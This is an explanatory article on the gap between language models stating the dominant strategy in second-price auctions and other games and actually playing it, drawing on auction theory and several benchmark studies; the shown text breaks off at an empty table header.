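# Stating the Dominant Strategy and Acting on It in Language Models

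## The dominant strategy in a second-price auction and what counts as knowing it

A dominant strategy is a way of playing that does at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. Most games don't have one, but economists have designed some auctions, and some procedures for matching students to schools, in which every participant does. In these auctions, the dominant strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, and in the matching procedures it is to list the schools in the order you prefer them. Rules with this property are called strategy-proof. Large language models can often state this advice and defend it, but some bid a different amount when experimenters make them bidders.

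Researchers have measured that mismatch in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing. Telling them apart takes a little auction theory, mainly why the truthful bid is dominant and how much a bidder can lose by departing from it.

### No bid does better than one's value

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid for a single item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Stamp sellers used the format as early as 1893, as Li (2024) notes in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, a survey of what makes such rules easy or hard to play. The economist William Vickrey analyzed the format in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, and economists often call it a Vickrey auction.

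The argument assumes private values, meaning that each bidder knows what the item is worth to them and would not change that figure after learning what others think of it. A painting bought for one's own wall fits this description, but one bought for resale does not, because its worth depends on what other people would pay. Experimenters create private values by assigning them. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran auctions among three language-model bidders, each of which received a whole-dollar value between $0 and $49, with every value equally likely. The winner earned its value minus the price. Because the experimenters know each bidder's value, they know the right bid and can identify errors, whereas an onlooker at a real auction rarely knows what the item is worth to a bidder.

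Suppose a bidder values the item at v and bids b, and the highest rival bid is m, which the bidder can't influence. The winner pays m, so the bidder gains v − m by winning and nothing by losing. Once the rivals have bid, b only determines which of these two payoffs the bidder gets.

- If m is below v, winning is profitable. A bid of v wins. Any other bid above m also wins, at exactly the same price, and any bid below m throws the profit away.
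- If m is above v, winning would mean paying more than the item is worth. A bid of v loses, which is the good outcome here. Any other bid below m loses too, and a bid above m wins at a loss.
- If m equals v, winning and losing are both worth zero, so the bid makes no difference.

A bidder who bids v therefore always gets the better of the two payoffs. Vickrey made the same point by considering deviations from v. Bidding below one's value can only reduce the chance of a profitable win, since it cannot affect the price, and bidding above it only adds wins that lose money.

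The truthful bid is *weakly* dominant, meaning that no other bid ever does better, though for many values of m some other bid does just as well. If bidders may name any amount, every other bid does worse for some value of m. For example, a bid of $31 on a value of $34 does worse when m is $32 or $33. When the permitted bids are far apart, another bid may do as well as the truthful one in every case. Bonanno (2015), in an open game theory textbook, works through an auction with bids in steps of $10 million in which the rival wins ties. A bidder with a value of $30 million gets the same payoff from bidding $40 million as from bidding $30 million, whatever the rival does, so both bids are dominant. Zhu and colleagues allowed bids to the cent, so in practice only the truthful bid is dominant.

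The proof holds regardless of how many rivals there are, how clever they are, or what range their values come from. It also holds whatever the bidder's appetite for risk, as long as they prefer more money to less. It does require that the bidders do not collude, a condition Vickrey stated, and that the bidder cares only about their own result. Bonanno points out that truthful bidding is no longer dominant for a spiteful bidder, who after losing would like the winner to pay as much as possible, or for a generous one. A losing bid can set the winner's price, so such a bidder has a reason to change it. The instructions in Zhu and colleagues' auctions define earnings as value minus price for a winner and no change for a loser, so a model that follows them has no reason to bid out of spite.

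The argument depends on charging the second-highest bid. Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid and found that it would not be an improvement. Under that rule, a bidder should bid somewhat above their value, because the second-highest bid may be above that value while the third-highest, which sets the price, is below it. How far above depends on what the others do. Under the second-price rule, a bidder can ignore the others, and Vickrey counted the saving in "mental strain" among its chief advantages. This makes the second-price auction a convenient test for a language model, since the model can bid correctly without predicting what anyone else will do.

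### What a wrong bid costs

Suppose a bidder has a value of $34 and faces two rivals who bid truthfully, with values spread evenly between $0 and $49. Treating values as continuous, the chance that both rivals bid below some amount x is (x/49)². The expected surplus from a bid of b adds up the gain 34 − m over every m below b, weighted by how likely that m is:

expected surplus = ∫₀ᵇ (34 − m) · (2m/49²) dm = (34b² − ⅔b³) / 2401

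The expected surplus is about $5.46 at b = 34 and about $5.34 at b = 31. Shading the bid (bidding below one's value) by three dollars therefore costs twelve cents, or roughly 2% of the expected surplus.

The loss is small because the lower bid changes the outcome only when the best rival bid falls between $31 and $34, which happens in about 8% of auctions. In those auctions, the bidder would also have paid nearly the full value, so the average profit forgone is only about $1.48. With whole-dollar values, as in the experiment, the result is nearly the same. The truthful bid earns $5.47 on average, and the lower bid again earns about $0.12 less.

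The table gives some other bids on the same $34 value, each figure rounded on its own.

| Bid | Deviation from value | Chance of winning | Expected surplus | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | −$17 | 12% | $2.73 | $2.73 |
| $24 | −$10 | 24% | $4.32 | $1.14 |
| $31 | −$3 | 40% | $5.34 | $0.12 |
| $34 | $0 | 48% | $5.46 | $0 |
| $37 | +$3 | 57% | $5.32 | $0.13 |

For modest errors, the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the deviation. One bid that misses by $10 costs $1.14 in expectation, while ten bids that each fall short by $1 cost about $0.14 in total, although the combined deviation is the same. The loss also depends on the bidder's value. At a value of $10, shading by $3 costs only three cents, but that is about a fifth of the bidder's expected surplus of roughly fourteen cents.

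The size of a bidder's deviation therefore shows how far it departs from the dominant strategy, but not how much money it loses by doing so, and there is no fixed ratio between the two. If a model underbids by three dollars on average, that does not mean it loses close to three dollars on average. Even when the loss is small, the deviation is not a reasonable choice, because bidding truthfully costs nothing extra and shading brings no benefit. But a small loss does give a bidder very little to learn from in its results. In the $31 example, the mistake changes the outcome in about one auction in twelve.

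At the extreme, a model's reasoning can be wrong and its bid harmless. Zhu and colleagues print a plan in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a value of $34 and bid $33.90 to raise its profit if it won. Under the second-price rule, a lower bid does not raise the winner's profit. But the lower bid loses nothing against truthful rivals with whole-dollar values, since none of them can bid between $33.90 and $34.

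### Rules that reward shading, and rules that make truth easier to find

GPT-4o's reasoning would have been sound in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. A bidder who bids their full value in that auction gains nothing, even if they win. Lowering the bid by a dollar adds a dollar to the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning, so the bidder has to balance the two. Vickrey showed that when N bidders have values spread evenly over the same range starting at zero, each should bid (N − 1)/N of their value. With three bidders, that is two thirds, so a bidder with a value of $34 should bid about $22.67.

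Bidding two thirds of one's value in the first-price auction is an equilibrium strategy, not a dominant one. It is best if the rivals also bid two thirds of their values, but may not be best otherwise. It earns the same $5.46 in expectation as truthful bidding in the second-price auction, through a 48% chance of winning and a margin of $11.33. Bidding the same $22.67 in a second-price auction against truthful rivals lowers the expected surplus by about $1.41, a quarter of the total. Whether "Bid below my value to keep a margin" is good advice thus depends on the payment rule, and a reader cannot grade it without knowing which auction the bidder is in. Li recounts that Google, when it began to sell advertising by auction, wrongly claimed that its format was strategy-proof and cited Nobel Prize-winning theory in support.

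Other rule changes keep truthful bidding dominant but make that strategy easier to find. In a clock auction, the price starts low and rises in steps, and at each step bidders say only whether they will stay or leave for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder left. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the price rose by $0.50 at a time and bidders did not learn when others left. Vickrey regarded the rising auction and the sealed second-price auction as logically equivalent, with the price at which a bidder quits serving as the bid. They are equivalent in theory, but both people and language models have played the clock version more accurately.

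Li explains the human difference by a property called obvious strategy-proofness. A mechanism has it if, wherever a player could first depart from truthful play, the worst result of staying truthful is at least as good as the best result of departing. Suppose a bidder has a value of $34 and the clock stands at $20. A bidder who stays, planning to leave at $34, either wins at a price no higher than $34 or buys nothing, so the worst result is zero. Leaving now yields zero for certain. Once the clock has passed $34, truthful play means leaving, which yields zero, while staying yields zero at best and otherwise a loss. The bidder doesn't need to consider what the rivals are doing at either point.

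The sealed auction fails this test even though it is strategy-proof. For a bidder who values the item at $34, the worst result of bidding truthfully is zero profit, when a rival outbids her. The best result of bidding $37 is a profit of $34, when both rivals bid nothing. The higher bid can therefore look attractive until she holds the rivals' bids fixed and compares the two options case by case. If both rivals bid nothing, a bid of $34 also wins, at the same price. Li calls this case-by-case comparison thinking contingently about other players' unobserved moves. The three-case proof uses this reasoning, but a bidder in a clock auction does not need it.

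The other setting in which experimenters have tested models is matching procedures. In deferred acceptance, students rank schools, and schools have a priority order over students. Every student applies to their top-ranked school. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and a school may now replace a student it was holding with a new applicant who has higher priority. The procedure ends when no school rejects anyone. Because no seat is final until then, applying first to a school that is unlikely to accept them doesn't hurt a student's chances at their second choice, so truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for students.

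The guarantee covers only the side that proposes. The clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to their first jobs once ran the procedure with hospitals proposing, and it mistakenly told applicants that ranking jobs truthfully was in their interest, as Li also recounts. It has since switched to a version in which applicants propose. Here too, a change in the rules made the same advice, "report your true preferences", very nearly correct.

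### Measuring the error

The basic measure for auctions is the bid deviation, b − v, which is the bid minus the bidder's value. It is negative when a model shades its bid and positive when it overbids. The average of b − v shows which way a model leans, but errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that bids $3 too much half the time and $3 too little the other half has an average deviation of zero, while its average |b − v|, which ignores the sign of each error, is $3. Zhu and colleagues report both averages but calculate them from somewhat different sets of baseline auctions, so the two figures for a model are not directly comparable. Neither average measures how many dollars of surplus the model loses.

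### Three comparisons under one name

The phrase "knowing-doing gap" comes from management writing. In *The knowing-doing gap*, Pfeffer and Sutton (2000) asked why so many firms fail to do what they know they should. They warned executives against letting plans, meetings and presentations take the place of action.

By 2024 the phrase had reached research on language models. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a benchmark made of video games, used it to describe how models played the dungeon game NetHack. The models often left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game at once, but when asked in a separate conversation, they correctly answered that leaving was fatal. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, credit the term to that work and to another paper of the same year, and define it as a model's inability to act on knowledge it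 has or on consequences it can describe. They measured something different, however. They had models reason in writing about which of several options to pick and then pick one in the same response, and checked the pick against the reasoning.

So the same name already covers two comparisons, and the auction studies add another. Suppose a model is asked which strategy is best in a second-price auction, and it replies that bidding one's value is dominant. In a fresh conversation, it is given the rules and a value of $34. It writes that it will bid $31, a little under its value, to keep a margin, and then does so. The bid is inconsistent with the quiz answer but matches the stated plan, which is the short text a model writes just before it bids. Now suppose the prompt also explains that the bid decides whether one wins and not what one pays. The model writes "I will bid $34" and bids $34. Its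 bid has improved, but it still hasn't written why $34 is right.

If a model states the dominant strategy correctly in a quiz but bids differently, that would show that it can produce the correct advice under one prompt and does not use it under another. How much knowledge this implies is debatable. "Second-price auction" and "dominant strategy" appear together in many textbooks, so a model may repeat the associated answer without being able to derive it. The bidding prompt may also fail to elicit the advice, in which case the model has not considered and rejected it.

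Comparing the stated plan with the bid removes that last difficulty, since the plan is already in the response when the model produces the bid. If the two differ, that would be the most literal case of saying one thing and doing another, and the failure would lie between the plan and the act. If a wrong bid matches the plan, the error was already in the plan. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, which used models from 2024 and early 2025, bids mostly matched the plans. They do not treat a plan as a record of the computation behind the bid, and even a close match would not prove that the plan caused the bid.

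The comparison of changes uses averages. Researchers add a scaffold, which is text that guides the model's reasoning without changing the rules of the game, and then measure across all responses whether bids moved closer to value and whether more plans contained the right explanation. If the two averages moved together, researchers could judge a scaffold by reading the plans; otherwise, they would have to check the bids. In either case, every bid could still match its own plan, as in the invented case, so averages that move separately are not evidence that models disregard their plans. The result also depends on what researchers count as a right explanation. Zhu and colleagues searched the plans for set phrasings, such as a correct statement of the payment rule. Some scaffolds contain the words being searched for, so a rise in those words may only mean that models are repeating the prompt.

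None of the three comparisons identifies a cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three candidate explanations for a gap between knowing and doing in language models: the model lacks the capacity, it has the capacity but does not use it unprompted, or it has the relevant internal representations but they are not connected to its choice of action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of models that navigate grid worlds described in text, measures separately whether information is available to a model and whether the model's action fits that information. These measurements do not determine why each failure occurs. A bid of $31 on a value of $34 after a perfect quiz answer is compatible with all three explanations. The model may still lack the capacity, because a model can recite the textbook sentence without being able to apply it.

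## Tests that ask for the best strategy without any play

Researchers have tested models on the definition of a dominant strategy and on finding the dominant action in an unfamiliar payoff table. The second task requires the model to make several comparisons correctly on its own.

### Dominance questions in STEER

In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) divided rational decision-making into 64 skills, from arithmetic to auction design. They wrote templates for 49 of these skills and used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to turn the templates into 24,500 multiple-choice questions. Two people checked a sample of the questions and accepted 98.5% of it. The researchers then tested 14 models on the questions.

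Several of the skills concern dominance: choosing a dominant action, avoiding an action that is never a best response, and removing such actions repeatedly, first one's own and then the opponent's. The example question for the first skill is what the column player should do in this table.

| | Column plays X | Column plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays X** | 5, 10 | 4, 5 |
| **Row plays Y** | 0, 3 | 8, −3 |

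The second number in each cell is the column player's payoff. If the row player chooses X, the column player gets 10 from X and 5 from Y. If the row player chooses Y, the column player gets 3 from X and −3 from Y. X gives the column player a higher payoff in both cases, so it is strictly dominant. The truthful bid in a second-price auction is only weakly dominant, which makes it harder to spot. A good score on such questions therefore would not show that a model could work out the right bid.

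Raman and colleagues used a scale on which random guessing earns 0 and answering every question correctly earns 1. Even the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged only 0.33, with 63.6% of its answers correct. On questions about best responses, which state the opponent's action and ask only for the action with the highest payoff, it scored −0.12, slightly worse than guessing. In one example question, a company's only competitor has decided not to spend on marketing. Spending would earn the company 10 and not spending would earn it 3. A dominant action is a best response to everything the opponent might do, so a model that can't find the best response to one known action is unlikely to find a dominant one. On questions about repeatedly removing dominated actions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.07 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.07.

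Some of this may reflect trouble with reading tables rather than with strategy. Raman and colleagues suspected as much and described some of the games in words. Every model improved overall when the prompt asked for an explanation, and worked examples also helped, so Raman and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds. The models they tested are also now three years old. Oddly, the models did better at finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, than at removing dominated actions, which the benchmark lists as a prerequisite. Raman and colleagues attributed this to their equilibrium questions, which a model could evidently answer without being able to remove dominated actions.

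STEER approaches auctions mostly from the organizer's side. In one example question, the second-highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and the model has to decide whether truthful bidding is dominant. It is not, although the wording resembles a second-price auction. If a bidder values the item at $34 and the rivals bid $30 and $20, a truthful bid is the highest and loses, while a bid of $25 comes second and wins, for a profit of $9. A model that reacts to the phrase "second-highest" would get this wrong. Other questions concern which format earns the seller the most. None of the printed examples covers how much to bid in an ordinary second-price auction.

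The successor benchmark, *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), doesn't fill that gap. It tested 27 models on the logic of supply and demand in markets where no single participant can move the price, so strategy plays no part and dominance doesn't come up. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did best on every skill tested. The other models often worked backwards from the answer options instead of solving the problem, and some gave a sound answer to a simpler question than the one asked. Models could also work backwards from the options in a multiple-choice question on the second-price auction if "bid your value" were among them.

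### When a correct definition is evidence of understanding

Teachers infer from a few exam answers that a student understands a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked what justifies that inference and whether it carries over to language models. They explain that it works for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of orderly ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A question about the definition is therefore enough to expose the mistake, and a person who answers it correctly can very probably recognize and write haikus.

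They put this formally. Take all the strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f labels each string x as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is then a minimal set of strings S for which the following is true:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

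In words, any person who gets the keystone right understands the whole concept. But the guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it may pass the keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's sham villages. An exam written for people is a valid test of a model if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's.

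The keystone question might be what to bid in a second-price auction and why. On this account, a person who answers with the case-by-case proof that bidding one's true value is best should bid $34 for an item worth $34 to them, but a model might give the same proof and bid $31.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, its premise about people is an empirical claim, which Mancoridis and colleagues support by pointing to how exams work rather than by testing anyone. Second, a single wrong label makes f differ from f*, so an expert who miscounts syllables once would also fail to meet the definition. The framework cannot separate a careless slip from a misunderstanding, so the frequency and type of models' errors matter a lot.

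### Defining a concept and then using it

To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues had seven models define 32 concepts: 12 literary devices, 11 psychological biases and nine ideas from game theory. The game theory list includes strict dominance, weak dominance, iterated dominance and best response. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Whenever a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to use it in these tasks:

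- Classification, in which the model decides whether an example really is an instance of the concept. For game theory, economics PhD students supplied the examples, ten for each concept, half of them false.
- Generation, in which the model writes an instance that meets extra conditions. For dominance, that meant constructing a payoff table in which one player (or both) has a dominant strategy with particular payoffs.
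- Editing, in which the model changes an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one.

In the dominance tasks, changing a single payoff can change whether a strategy is dominant. Suppose a player's top row pays 4 or 2, depending on the opponent's move, and the bottom row pays 4 or 1. The top row is weakly dominant. If the bottom row's 4 becomes a 3, the top row is strictly dominant, and if it becomes a 5, neither row is dominant. A program checked the games that models wrote and edited, so these results don't depend on anyone's personal judgment, as results for poems or biases might.

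Models got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong, which the paper's headline figure expresses as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that a rate of 1 would match guessing. The table below undoes the doubling. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which each model produced an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then, in a new query, judged whether its output was an instance.

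| Model | Classification errors | Generation errors | Editing errors | Disagreement with own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
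| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

(The overall figure in the last column also covers two small OpenAI reasoning models.)

These rates pool all three subjects, so they are not error rates for dominance alone. The dominance sample is also small. Each model wrote only one game per concept, so strict and weak dominance together account for 14 of the 224 generated answers. The table does support giving correct definitions less weight in general as evidence of understanding. Among models released in 2024 and early 2025, about two in five correct definitions were followed by a failed attempt to construct an example.

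Mancoridis and colleagues conclude from the last column that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That explanation fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves nearly a third of the time. It is a poor fit for DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length before it answers, because that model almost always agreed with its own output and still got 39% of the generation tasks wrong. Its errors look more like stable mistakes or failures to satisfy several conditions at once. In an auction, a model with conflicting versions of the rule might bid correctly on the next attempt, while a model with a stable mistake would repeat it.

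A second, automated procedure gave similar results. When a model had answered a question from MMLU (a large exam-style benchmark) correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded the answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers on purpose, to catch a grader that approves everything. The grades differed from what they should have been about 31% of the time (0.62 after doubling). Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model may also make a mistake and then grade it as correct. The bound holds only if every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept, but an arithmetic slip or an ambiguous question would also produce one.

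They also take up two objections to the main experiment. The first is that a single definition is too weak a keystone, since a teacher would want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understood it. So they simulated a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, and found that performance on further questions improved only modestly. This answers the objection well, and suggests that adding a few more questions wouldn't make a quiz much more trustworthy. The second objection is that the tasks may be too hard for people as well. They give examples of errors that no person who understood the concept would make, but they report no human scores on the same tasks, so it is hard to know how much of the 40% is peculiar to models. Many students who can define weak dominance might make mistakes when asked to construct a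 payoff table that meets given requirements.

### The two-player guessing game

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a model acts well but can't say why. The evidence comes from a game in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Tied players share the prize. With many players, the best number depends on what everyone else picks, but with only two, the lower number always wins.

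To see why, call the numbers x and y, where x is the lower. Their average, (x + y)/2, is halfway between them. The target is two thirds of the average, or (x + y)/3, which is below the halfway point and therefore closer to x. If the picks are 20 and 50, for example, the average is 35 and the target is about 23.3, which is 3.3 away from 20 and 26.7 away from 50. The same reasoning works for any fraction below one.

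No pick is lower than 0, so 0 beats every other number and ties with another 0. It also does at least as well as a pick of 10, whatever the opponent picks. If the opponent picks more than 10, both 0 and 10 win. If the opponent picks exactly 10, 0 wins and 10 ties. If the opponent picks less than 10, 10 loses, while 0 wins or ties. The same is true of every other number, so 0 is weakly dominant, and as in the second-price auction, a player can ignore what the opponent is likely to do. With three players, 0 is no longer dominant. If the other two pick 30 and 60, a pick of 0 makes the target 20, and the player who picked 30 wins.

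Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models 16 versions of the game, 50 times each. They described the opponents in the prompt and asked which number the model would choose and why. Two versions had two players. The human averages come from an earlier experiment with players of the same kinds.

| Player | Average pick, first-year economics student as opponent | Average pick, member of a conference audience as opponent |
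|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.96 | 16.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.60 | 19.54 |
| Gemini Flash | 22.58 | 5.54 |
| Claude Sonnet | 21.70 | 13.88 |
| Llama | 18.66 | 0.88 |
| People | 35.57 | 21.73 |

Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* that the Gemini, Claude and Llama models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, all versions from 2025.

GPT-4o then sorted the 500 two-player explanations, using instructions that stated that 0 is weakly dominant. None of them met the criterion, which was to say that 0 is at least as good as any other number whatever the opponent does. Calling 0 the equilibrium wasn't enough. For example, a printed answer from GPT-4o mini assumed that students would pick about 50, calculated two thirds of that as roughly 33, allowed for some students thinking the same way, and settled on 22. That approach is reasonable against a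 large group, but against one opponent 22 loses to every lower number.

On average, all five models picked lower numbers against the conference audience than against the student. Alekseenko and colleagues count this among the signs that models adapt sensibly to their opponents, which it would be in a game with many players. With two players, though, 0 is the best choice against any opponent, so a model that understood the dominance argument would have no reason to adapt. But the prompt also told the model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so in the student version it may have been imitating a first-year student.

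Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that every model failed to play the dominant strategy, but this is too strong for Llama. Its average of 0.88 against the conference audience, with a standard deviation of 4.35, is possible only if most of its picks were 0. People did worse in the original experiment, where 37% of the conference audience and 10% of the students chose 0. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) treats finding the dominant strategy in the two-player game as a mark of high strategic ability in human subjects. By that standard, Llama would usually pass against the conference audience but usually fail against the student. Even when it chose 0, it never gave the argument that makes 0 correct.

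This is limited evidence that the models did not know the dominant-strategy argument, because the prompt asked for a number and a reason, not whether either player had a dominant strategy. Some of the models might have given the argument if asked directly. Alekseenko and colleagues had also planned to check whether models that identified the dominant strategy went on to play it, but they could not because no model identified it.

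### No quiz followed by a bid

The check that matters for auctions is to quiz a model on the second-price auction and then have the same model bid in one. A brief search found no study that does this. The plans that Zhu and colleagues collected come from the bidding itself, so they are not quiz answers. The claim that models "know" the dominant strategy in this auction therefore rests on the strategy being textbook material.

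Dominant strategies are textbook material, which is a decent reason to expect models to state them correctly. In the potemkin experiment, models correctly defined nearly every term on a list that included some as obscure as "anacoluthon". But familiarity is a poor reason to expect models to apply what they can state. Best responses are also textbook material, and GPT-4 Turbo was no better than chance at finding them. Familiar text may even mislead models. In the two-player guessing game, they used the reasoning that suits the better-known version with many players.

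The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers would ask a model many times what a bidder with a given value should bid, then have it bid with the same values in separate conversations, so that a correct answer to the question couldn't help it bid. The questions should also cover auctions where the well-known answer, bidding one's value, is wrong, such as one in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. A model that gives the same answer there has probably recognized the wording rather than worked through the rules. Disguising the rules would help for the same reason. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) describes a replay of the two-player guessing game that reworded the instructions so that models could rely less on published analyses.

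If the quiz and the auction are in separate conversations, individual answers can't be matched to individual bids, so a study would compare how often the model answers correctly with how often it bids its value. A model that gave the right answer in 95% of quizzes and bid its value in 60% of auctions would have a gap of 35 percentage points. A model that scored 60% on both would have no gap, even though it bid wrongly just as often.

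## Written plans compared with the bids that follow them

Two groups of researchers have compared the plans models write while bidding with the bids they then make. The larger dataset, from Zhu and colleagues, contains 21,990 plans from four models released in 2024 and early 2025. Those models mostly bid the amounts they had planned. Their errors were usually already in the plans, and they seldom planned to bid the item's true value.

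### Priorities and bids in AucArena

The earlier comparison comes from AucArena, a simulated auction house that Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) described in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*. A program auctions a series of items to models with limited budgets, which raise their bids until only one is still bidding. Each item resells for twice its starting price. The bidders aren't told this value and instead get an estimate that is 10% too high, so a bidder that trusts the estimate may win an item at a loss.

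Before the first sale, each model writes a plan that gives every item a priority from 1 (expendable) to 3 (essential), and it revises the plan after each sale. Chen and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether models bid more often on items they had given a higher priority. The correlation is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated.

In an early version of the experiment, with ten items and two bidders, GPT-4's opening priorities correlated at only 0.16 with the number of bids it placed on each item. The priorities it set just before each sale correlated at 0.62. For Claude 2, the figures were 0.31 and 0.63. For PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, both were close to zero, and Chen and colleagues concluded that it bid at random, regardless of its plan.

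Even the correlation of 0.62 is hard to interpret. A model that gives an item high priority may place one bid if its rival drops out at once and ten if the rival persists, so the number of bids partly measures the rival's persistence. A priority of 3 also doesn't specify a price. And because one budget has to cover all ten sales, the best bid on one item depends on how the other sales will go. These auctions have no dominant strategy, so there is no simple way to check whether a plan was good.

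AucArena provides some evidence that planning affects bidding. Chen and colleagues had three copies of the same model compete, one without a plan, one with a fixed plan and one that kept updating its plan. The copies with a plan earned more than the one without, and updating the plan raised profits further.

The second-price auction with private values allows a much clearer comparison between a model's plan and its bid. Each model submits one bid and can write down the amount first, and researchers know the correct amount.

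### Baseline bids

Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B because these models could follow the rules but still made enough mistakes to study. Each auction had three bidders. Each bidder received a separate prompt with the rules and its value for the item, and had to write a plan of at most 50 words and then a bid. The auctions were independent, so the models could not learn from earlier results.

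With only the rules in the prompt, all four models bid too little on average: Claude by $0.49, Gemini by $1.63, GPT-4o by $3.28 and Gemma by $5.27. Some bids were $10 to $20 away from the value. Claude's average error is small partly because its overbids and underbids cancel. In a slightly different set of baseline auctions, its bids were on average $2.02 above or below the value.

People, by contrast, tend to overbid. In a 1993 laboratory experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, 67% of bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value, 27% were at it and 6% were below. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures and compares the bids of several models with those of people. Its team overlaps with the one that produced the plan record, and they ran three of the same four models in a nearly identical auction.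 GPT-4o and Gemini again mostly underbid. Claude overbid in about two thirds of the cases where its bid differed from its value by more than 2%.

The sizes of the errors varied more than their direction. GPT-4o's average error in Shah and colleagues' auctions was 8.7% of the average value, or about $2.10. In Zhu and colleagues' baseline, its average error must have been at least $3.28, because it underbid by that much on average. GPT-4o's bids were therefore more than a dollar closer to its values, on average, in Shah and colleagues' auctions, although the two auctions were almost the same. These averages may change with the prompt or the set of auctions.

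### How the researchers sorted the plans

Of the 21,990 plans, 14,073 come from sealed second-price auctions, with about 3,500 from each model. Another 7,407 are GPT-4o's plans for first- and third-price auctions, and 510 come from clock auctions. Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to measure the effects of adding or changing prompt text, so they tested twenty altered prompts alongside the plain rules. Most of the second-price plans respond to altered prompts, and the totals below pool the second-price plans from all prompts.

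A program searched every plan for 18 features, using lists of typical phrases. The features include an intention to bid below, at or above one's value, a correct statement of the payment rule, worry about overpaying, and speculation about rivals. Zhu and colleagues began with the vocabulary of auction theory, such as "no risk" and "can't lose", but found almost none of it in the plans. They then rebuilt part of the list around words the models did use, such as "profit margin" and "buffer". Further rules assigned each plan one main type based on its features.

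As a check, they had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label 2,573 plans, including some by newer models. This judge saw the text of the plan and the auction format, but not the value, the bid or the program's label. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of plans on which the two labels agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. With ten types, the judge and the program agreed on 43% of plans, for a kappa of 0.36. After Zhu and colleagues merged similar types into six broader ones, agreement rose to 64% and kappa to 0.55. The six-type figures imply a chance agreement of about 20%, so the judge and the program exceeded chance by 44 percentage points out of a possible 80.

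The judge and the program agreed only modestly. Agreement was lowest for the type "avoid overpayment", where the judge accepted 6% of the program's labels. It classed most of those plans as attempts to keep a profit margin or as statements that truthful bidding is right. Agreement with a second language model is also weaker evidence than agreement with a careful human reader. Zhu and colleagues had written a procedure for a person to label about 100 plans but had not yet carried it out. The shares of each type are therefore rough estimates.

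### The amount in the plan and the amount of the bid

Comparing dollar amounts takes much less interpretation. Depending on the model, 80% to 93% of the plans include a dollar amount to bid. The correlation between that amount and the actual bid is between 0.97 and 0.99 for every model.

A correlation this high is less impressive than it sounds. Values range from $0 to $49, and both the planned and the actual bid tend to rise with the value. Whole-dollar values spread evenly over that range have a standard deviation of about $14.40. If planned bids vary about as much, and a model then misses its own plan by a random amount with a standard deviation of $2, the correlation is still

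14.4 / √(14.4² + 2²) ≈ 0.99

The average gap between the planned and actual bids is more informative. The table compares it with the average distance between the bid and the bidder's value. The last column gives the share of plans that correctly stated whether the model would bid below, at or above value.

| Model | Planned bid to actual bid | Actual bid to value | Direction as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
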